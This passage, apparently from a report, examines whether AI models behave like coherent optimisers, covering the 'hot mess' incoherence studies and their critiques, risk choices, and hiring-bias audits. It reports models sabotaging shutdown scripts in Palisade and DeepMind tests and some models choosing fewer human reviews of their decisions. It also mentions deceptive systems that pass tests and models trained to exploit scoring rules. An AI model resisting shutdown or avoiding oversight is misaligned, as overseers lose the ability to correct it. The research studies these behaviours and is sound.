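With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess, because the lower number always wins. The target is two-thirds of the average, so it lies below the midpoint between the two guesses. If one player picks 20 and the other 30, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, so 20 wins. Choosing 0 can therefore never lose, and economists call it a weakly dominant strategy. An explicit optimiser could find this by checking all 10,201 pairs of numbers. Against first-year economics students, the models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the researchers found no reply that correctly explained the dominant strategy. Most people also missed it in the original experiment, where 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of an expert conference audience chose 0.

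These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of their guesses were unstable. When the researchers reworded the two-thirds game, GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 22 to 34. The newer models were stable on the token gamble, but it requires only one multiplication and a comparison, so their stability doesn't show whether they would now find the dominant strategy.

The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found that language models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. A model that shares money it could keep is not maximising its own expected payoff, though it may be maximising something else, such as both players' combined payoff.

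### Moral choices

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models in the preprint were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, they had a stronger omission bias than people, more often endorsing doing nothing.

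A second study, with 490 participants, confirmed the omission bias and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a nurse asks "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", a model that answers no to both has given contradictory advice.

The second of these biases is easier to call irrational, because no moral theory makes the right act depend on whether someone asks about doing it or about not doing it. The first, a preference for inaction, can be a considered position. A program that maximised the expected number of lives saved would treat acts and omissions alike, but many moral philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

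It is unclear whether newer models still show either bias. Mikaelson and colleagues removed any mention of an existing policy from their scenarios, partly because Cheung and colleagues had shown that such wording could affect models' choices. This made the measurements of risk cleaner but removed the feature most likely to reveal omission bias.

### When ignoring the context is rational

The case for maximising expected value is strongest in a long series of small, independent bets. Suppose a system must choose a hundred times between the 20-token gamble and a certain 8 tokens. Always taking the sure amount earns 800 tokens. Always gambling earns 1,000 on average, with a less than 2 per cent chance of ending below 800, so a cautious model would almost certainly do worse. A model would also have no good reason to change its choice because of an irrelevant detail such as the day of the week.

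For a single large bet, however, the amount of money is no longer a good measure of its value. Someone with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of their total wealth would give up practically nothing to avoid a $10 gamble of the kind Mikaelson and colleagues used, but about 13 per cent of the expected value to avoid the $10 million one. The leading models' greater caution at higher stakes is roughly consistent with the expected-utility theorem for such a person, and is arguably more sensible than the weaker models' indifference to scale. But the prompt did not mention anyone's savings, so the models may equally have learned this caution from text about people.

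In richer scenarios, someone also has to decide which quantity to average. One scenario offers a teachers' pension fund a sure return of 7 per cent a year for ten years, or an even chance of 12 per cent or 2 per cent a year. The options tie on average annual return. Averaging the final value of the fund favours the gamble, which multiplies the money by 2.16 on average, compared with 1.97 for the sure return. But if the fund must grow by at least 80 per cent to pay the pensions it owes, the sure option always succeeds and the gamble fails half the time. Each calculation is correct, and the term "expected value" does not specify which one the teachers need. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became cautious in this scenario, although they ignored the context almost everywhere else.

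The scenario about autonomy offers an AI system a choice between a guaranteed number of decisions per hundred that it may make without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. When the guarantee was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. The prompt did not say that more unreviewed decisions would be better. The two models assumed this, apparently because the scenario contained a number that could go up. Claude Opus 5 preferred a guarantee of only 14 to the gamble, explaining that oversight catches errors it might not notice. The other two models overlooked this benefit, however stable the calculation made their answers.

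Opus 5's attention to context does not always lead to good judgement. The researchers print two of its replies to the pension question when the sure return was 5 per cent. In one, Opus 5 took the sure return, arguing that it was better for anyone with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5, on a standard scale where 0 is neutral. In the other, it took the gamble, arguing that this was better even at a coefficient of 10. For a single draw that lasts ten years, the gamble is worth a sure return of about 3.7 per cent a year at a coefficient of 5 and 2.8 per cent at 10. Both are below 5 per cent, so the first reply is correct. In the second, Opus 5 appears to have applied the formula to one year's growth instead of ten.

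A better test would change relevant and irrelevant details separately. In the pension scenario, a tester could vary how much the fund owes and, independently, the order of the options. A good adviser's choice would change with the amount owed but not with the order. If neither change affects a model's choice, the model isn't taking the teachers' needs into account. Even if the amount owed does affect its choice, the model can't be relied on to act on those needs if the order affects it too.

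## Whether model errors are systematic or random

A language model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. A user can often catch a random error by asking again, but a systematic error recurs, as KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones did. The difference also matters for forecasting how more capable systems will fail. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal will keep failing in the same way, whereas the failures of a system without a stable goal will vary.

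In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. An agent behaves coherently if it acts as though it is pursuing one fixed, consistent set of goals. The conjecture contradicts the argument that capable agents will come to act as expected-utility maximisers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes the first evidence, a small survey. Four people drew up lists of AI models, well-known people, other living things and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living things, AI models and institutions alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

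These rankings are the opinions of eleven people, who disagreed much more about coherence than about intelligence. A sea anemone's goals are also easier to identify than a corporation's, so the rankers may have mistaken complicated goals for a lack of goals.

### Dividing an error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues then measured AI models directly. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into statistical bias and variance.

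Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model answers A in 80 per cent of attempts and B in the rest. If A is written as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), the model's average answer is (0.8, 0.2). The distance between two answers is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

- The error is the average distance from the model's answers to the correct one. A right answer has a distance of 0 and a wrong one has a distance of 2, so the error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.
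- The squared bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.
- The variance is the average distance from the model's answers to its average answer, which is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance, here 0.32 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8. A model that always answers B has an error-incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. To calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error.

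This example uses the Brier score, which is based on squared distances. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic penalty, like the one used to train models to predict the next word. The team found similar trends with both.

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times on different data. Hägele's team instead kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling of its answers. For two sets of questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets of examples with three attempts each. The variance for those questions therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

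### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaged answers

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The team grouped the tasks by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, then calculated error-incoherence for each group.

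Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which suggests those questions were harder. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

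Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. The team grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

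Averaging several answers made errors less random. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. In the example above, averaging ten answers would lower the variance from 0.32 to 0.032, the total error from 0.4 to 0.112, and error-incoherence from 0.8 to about 0.29. An agent cannot average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

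### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele's team also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to copy an explicit optimiser. The optimiser searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly moving a fixed distance in the steepest downhill direction. The transformers were trained on 20,000 of these descents to predict the next step from a position written out in digits. The team then ran them for 2,048 steps on their own.

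Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The largest networks still followed the optimiser's path almost perfectly.

The "variance" in this experiment came from using 4,096 different starting points. It did not come from repeating runs, because the transformers always chose their most likely output and so would take the same path each time from the same starting point. Suppose the lowest point of a one-dimensional bowl is at 0 and a network always stops halfway there. If it starts at −10 it ends at −5, and if it starts at 10 it ends at 5. Over these two runs its average end point is 0, so it has no bias and a variance of 25, although it makes the same mistake each time.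 The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger imitators behave more randomly.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the interpretation of bias. A small network that misses the lowest point because it cannot calculate the steps has a large bias, but it has not adopted a different goal. Learning to calculate better would reduce that bias whether or not larger systems were likely to acquire their own goals.

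### How rare optimisers are

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its present state determines what it does next, or at least how likely each next step is. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random has zero probability of being one, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. They conclude that nobody should expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort to make it one.

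The LessWrong essay answers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, as do systems that can do arithmetic, yet training has produced both. Training makes thousands of small changes in a chosen direction, so a property's rarity among all possible systems is little guide to how likely training is to produce it. The measure-zero argument also applies only to exact optimisers. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5 but a 2 per cent chance of falling between 0.49 and 0.51, and a system can be useful or dangerous even if it is only roughly an optimiser.

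This leaves the weaker claim that making a model behave like an optimiser takes effort. The essay points out that AI companies are making that effort when they train agents to complete long, difficult tasks. It is still unknown whether such training teaches a model to pursue goals reliably before it teaches the right goals, and we can't infer the answer from how rare optimisers are.

The team's second argument is stronger. Random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Suppose each step of a journey adds an independent error with a standard deviation of one metre. After 100 steps the standard deviation of the total error is ten metres, and after 10,000 it is a hundred. If the traveller removes half of the accumulated error before each new step, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.15 metres. Whether a capable agent drifts on long tasks therefore depends heavily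 on how well it checks its own work, for example by running a program's tests after each change. Developers can train and measure this ability.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

The essay mainly criticises the word "incoherence", which suggests confusion in ordinary English. The measure does not reflect how often a model fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that is almost always right can score close to 1 if its rare mistakes are scattered. A very capable system with a score near 1 might still carry out long plans successfully almost every time.

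The essay also argues that the paper's emphasis is selective. The abstract highlights that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but according to the essay, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments on size. For Gemma 3, it fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

A member of the research team replied below the essay, agreeing with some of the criticisms and saying that the term "coherence" had caused confusion. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise and acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post and paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and call the result about long tasks their most robust.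 They explain that they wanted to separate the type of error from its frequency because total error falls anyway as models improve.

The post still argues that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained for. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The experiments cannot rule out two kinds of systematic failure. The essay mentions the first, deceptive systems that behave well under test and pursue another goal later. Such a system would answer correctly during the test, so its few errors could well be scattered. The paper raises the second, training on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed that training had rewarded the right thing. Where it has not, they expect the resulting bias to dominate eventually,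 because a more capable model comes closer to whatever its training rewarded. For example, a route planner that perfectly minimises minutes will deliver Eastgate's parcels late every day, so its errors will have no variance.

### A score that rises with accuracy

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem when they applied the released code to invented sets of answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine had an error-incoherence of 1.000, the maximum. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored only 0.125, even though both models depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts.

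The cause is the way the logarithmic version averages answers. In the standard multiple-choice format, each answer puts all its probability on one letter, and the code replaces zeros with 10⁻¹² so that it can take logarithms. It then averages the answers with a geometric mean, multiplying the nine probabilities for each option and taking the ninth root. Eight answers of A and one of B give about 0.05 for A and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for B. After the code rescales these numbers to add up to 1, the average puts almost all its probability on A. If A is correct, there is practically no bias, and the B answer counts entirely as variance.

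For a set of questions, the result is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ answers that are wrong.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and is right 80 per cent of the time on each of the other five. The strong model is right 95 per cent of the time on each of the ten.

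| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 95% |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 1 |

The strong model changes its answer half as often as the weak model but scores about six times as high. Its score is higher because it doesn't make the weak model's systematic mistakes. Graham and colleagues conclude that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

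Using squared distances does not remove the problem. If a model gives only two different answers to a question and one is correct, the squared version of error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers. This is why the model that was right 80 per cent of the time scored 0.8 in the first example. In the ten-question case, the weak model would score 0.13 and the strong one 0.95. Finding the same trend with both versions is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

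Graham's team then calculated four other measures from the original data: the entropy of the answers (how widely they are spread), how often two attempts disagreed, how often an answer differed from the most common one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true of the science questions. Larger models in these families therefore change their answers less often, even on hard questions.

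Error-incoherence is still useful for deciding how to deal with a model's mistakes. In the ten-question example, a majority vote over many attempts would correct all of the strong model's errors but leave the weak model wrong on five questions. If the strong model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, a majority vote over just three attempts would be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single answer. A high score means that repeated attempts can remove most of the remaining errors, but it doesn't mean that the model is erratic.

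### Whether the objection applies to long reasoning

Graham's team re-measured only the effect of size. Their objection does not easily explain the result about reasoning length. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so a score that tends to rise with accuracy should have fallen too, but it rose. The software test showed the same trend, and it uses squared differences over the unit tests that each repair passed instead of the geometric mean.

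Error-incoherence could also rise with reasoning length even if reasoning had no effect on the answers. The few errors on easy questions may be unusually systematic, for example because the official answer is wrong or a common misconception fits the question. On hard questions, a model may be guessing.

Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question helps here because the official answer and the misconceptions are the same for both. Suppose the short attempts at one question are right 40 per cent of the time and give a single wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. By the approximate formula, they score 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If the long attempts are also right 40 per cent of the time but the rest are split evenly between two wrong answers, they score 1, because their answers are more scattered even though their accuracy is the same.

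Even so, longer reasoning may not be what makes errors more random. A model may reason for longer on the attempts where it happens to be unsure, or a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the options than a short one. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors more random, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. An unusually long attempt seems more likely to be a sign of random error than its cause, and a user could treat it as a reason to ask again.

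*Latent Coherence* (2026) looked at a different kind of coherence, whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, and found no general link with length. For example, a model might put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and the chance of a parcel being late at 50 per cent if it rains and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a late parcel must then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. If the model gives 30 per cent when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent by 8 percentage points.

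The two most coherent models in that study reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Within each model, the link between reasoning length and inconsistency was weak and varied in direction. A GPT model reasoned slightly less on the items where it was inconsistent, and a Claude Haiku model slightly more. Between two wordings of the same question, the one that led to more reasoning was no more or less coherent for any model. So error-incoherence rose robustly with reasoning length in the original tests, but this pattern does not extend to every form of coherence.

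### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues identify two reasons other than confusion why a model's answers can vary. The question may be ambiguous, so the model may adopt one reasonable reading on one attempt and another on the next. The model may also be indifferent between the options but have to choose one anyway. GPT-4o may have been indifferent when choosing between lives in different countries, since it always chose "no preference" when Khan and colleagues offered that option.

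A dispute about shutdown shows how much ambiguity in instructions can matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down, but the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. To some readers, this looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested another explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions.

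The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit answers to all of them at the end. After its third request, it received a message that the next request would shut it down, so it could not both comply and finish the task. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

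| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

In the runs where the model didn't comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning about the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. When the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, it complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version of the clarified instructions.

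These figures also show that we can infer little about the causes of errors from error-incoherence. If every refusal to comply counts as the same wrong answer, the approximate formula gives a score of about 0.08 with no advance instruction, because the model departs from its usual behaviour in 7 per cent of runs and fails in 93 per cent. With the advance warning, it fails in only 16 per cent of runs, all of them departures from its usual behaviour, so the score rises to 1. One added sentence changes the failures from almost entirely systematic to entirely random. Yet an engineer could reduce the remaining failures by making the instructions clearer, without addressing randomness.

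The result doesn't show that models have no preference for staying switched on. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than its own wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a modified test or appear in more runs. They conclude that the behaviour depends too much on the wording for this test to be good evidence of self-preservation. They think it is better evidence of a risk of accidents, because a developer cannot foresee every conflict between instructions.

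A critic commenting on their post thought that "ambiguity" missed the point. The critic argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems has inferred that staying on helps it achieve its goal, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. A clear order can override that reasoning in one case, the critic said, but nobody can write such an order for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One reply distinguished this task-specific reasoning from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil, and held that the experiment gives no evidence of the general tendency.

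Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what will happen as models get better at planning. If they identify more situations where avoiding shutdown would help, resistance could become more systematic without any change in their goals.

### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions to test for incoherence that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain. Each question was either high-stakes or had a clearly best answer. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Models could answer in their own words and say if a question was unclear. A model that refused every time counted as consistent.

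The team asked each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The score for a question is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Raising e to the power H turns this into an effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers make one position, and an even split between two incompatible views makes two. If one answer in twenty contradicts the rest, H is about 0.20 and the effective number is 1.22.

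Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average H of 0.06, or 1.06 effective positions per question. A model would score about this if, on three questions in ten, one of its 20 answers contradicted the other 19, and on the rest all 20 were compatible. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

The sorting seems reliable. When the team shuffled the answers and had the judge sort them again, its verdict on whether a set contained more than one position was the same 92 per cent of the time. A much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched its verdicts equally often. The judge made no mistakes on 87 artificial sets of answers with known groupings, some with a single odd one out among twenty.

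The test detects only glaring contradictions, so a low score does not prove that a model is coherent in general. The questions also resemble the cases that companies train their assistants to handle, which favours commercial models. Most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, and the other three used little. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that errors become more scattered in long reasoning, but they show that this scatter does not extend to a model's basic stances on clear questions.

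Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow, bad examples did much worse. One had learned to write insecure code, which in earlier work had unexpectedly caused bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Its average H was 0.89, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

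Another model was trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers reported that it adopted his persona. But Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The training seems to have made the model bring up Hitler in many contexts without giving it a stable identity.

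Some of this inconsistency could come from a general loss of ability. The insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and one trained to exploit scoring rules lost 20. But the Hitler model's score didn't fall and it still contradicted itself, so reduced ability can't be the whole explanation. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped only partly. In two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency to the original model's level, though this was tried only a few times.

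Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a persistent bad goal, and usually report how often the models give harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 40 per cent of the time may do so on the same 40 per cent of questions every time, or on a random 40 per cent of attempts at every question. The first pattern would be much better evidence of a stable goal, and researchers can distinguish the two only by asking each question repeatedly.

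## Whether decisions about people are unbiased

People disagree about whether software is less prone to social bias than human officials. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found fourteen studies that compared how fair people consider human and algorithmic decisions, and the results were ambiguous. In some, people saw algorithms as fairer for simple tasks because they thought computers were objective and humans were biased. People tended to trust human decisions more for tasks that call for human skills, because they thought algorithms lack intuition.

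In an online experiment by Wolfgang Luhan and colleagues, participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute earnings between two players. Neuroscience News's *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports that over 60 per cent chose the algorithm, but that worries about human bias did not explain their preference. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, participants were still happier when a human decided.

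Opinions also depend on what people compare AI with. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job, and varied which question came first. People worried more about human recruiters if they had just considered AI, and less about AI if they had just considered human recruiters. Because the answers changed with the order of the questions alone, they are a poor guide to how biased either kind of recruiter is.

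### The dispute over COMPAS

Measuring bias directly requires a definition, and the two sides in the best-known dispute about an algorithm used incompatible ones. Courts in the United States use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted every score above "low" as higher risk.

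| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to get a lower-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the score, analysed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on comparisons like the one in the last row, where defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Northpointe also criticised some of ProPublica's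 statistical methods, which ProPublica defended in a *Technical Response to Northpointe*, but the two would still disagree about whether the score was biased if they both accepted every number in the table.

### Why one score cannot satisfy both sides

Suppose that half of group A will reoffend and a fifth of group B. A score flags people as high risk, and it works equally well in both groups in two respects. Its precision is 80 per cent, meaning that four in five of the people it flags do reoffend, and it catches 80 per cent of those who will reoffend. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

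| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The numbers of wrongly flagged people follow from the precision, because 400 is 80 per cent of 500 and 160 is 80 per cent of 200. A law-abiding member of group A is therefore four times as likely to be on the list as a law-abiding member of group B, although the score is calculated without using group membership.

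Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of reoffenders caught.

If two groups have different values of p, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the score makes no mistakes. Lowering group A's rate of false alarms to 5 per cent while keeping the precision at 80 per cent would mean flagging only 125 people in group A and catching 100 of its 500 reoffenders. Lowering it to 5 per cent while still catching 400 would require a precision of 94 per cent in group A, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B.

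The different arrest rates explain only part of the gap ProPublica found. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a precision of 61 per cent and caught 63 per cent of those arrested again. If both figures had been the same for each group, the formula implies that COMPAS would have wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of black non-reoffenders and 26 per cent of white ones. The actual gap was wider, mainly because the score caught 72 per cent of black reoffenders and only 52 per cent of white ones.

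Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions, the first being that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people in the group who score 0.3 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too.

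A calculation shows why the conditions conflict. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal its reoffending rate, 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If reoffenders average 0.7 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.3 in group A but 0.075 in group B. Raising the reoffenders' average narrows this difference, which disappears only when reoffenders all score 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

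The result holds whether an explicit optimiser, a trained network or a panel of human judges produces the scores. A judge who has never calculated a probability still detains some people who would not have reoffended, and the same arithmetic applies to how those mistakes divide between groups. Better prediction helps in all three cases. If the precision and the share of reoffenders caught both rose from 80 to 95 per cent, the false-alarm rates in the example would fall to 5 and 1.25 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4.

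Neither theorem shows that COMPAS is fair. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and shows that a score with equal predictive value can still lead to harsher penalties for one group. The arrest records may also be distorted. Suppose half of each group reoffended, but the police arrested every reoffender in group A and only two in five in group B. The recorded rates would be 50 and 20 per cent, and a score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate group A as riskier even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

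### Changing only the name

Comparing error rates requires knowing what people later did. A matched-pair audit avoids this requirement by submitting two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name, and comparing the decisions. Economists developed the method to test employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that distinctively black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

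This tests whether a decision-maker treats like cases alike, a standard that neither side used in the COMPAS dispute. The delivery program that always served Eastgate last would pass, because changing a resident's name would not change the route.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to fourteen language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job advertisements. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the candidate with the white name got a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the candidate with the black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 per cent of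 the total, close to the gap among human employers.

Every later model in the study either had no detectable racial gap or favoured black names, and most favoured women over men. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detectable | 5.80 towards women |
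| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards black names | 2.12 towards women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detectable | None detectable |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the older bias and then came closer to neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023, and the study did not examine how any of them was trained.

The average gap can also be small when many decisions depend on the name. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The reported gap of 3.01 points implies that it favoured the black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,460. These opposite effects mostly cancel out in the average, but in each of these pairs the rejected applicant would have got an interview under the other name.

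### Studies that disagree about the direction

Other hiring audits have found that models favour different groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Among candidates with comparable qualifications, the models tended to score women higher and black men lower. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another varied the gender, caste and region suggested by names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

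Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that AI models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with the same résumé. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1 and 2.8 per cent. When GPT-4o mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899.

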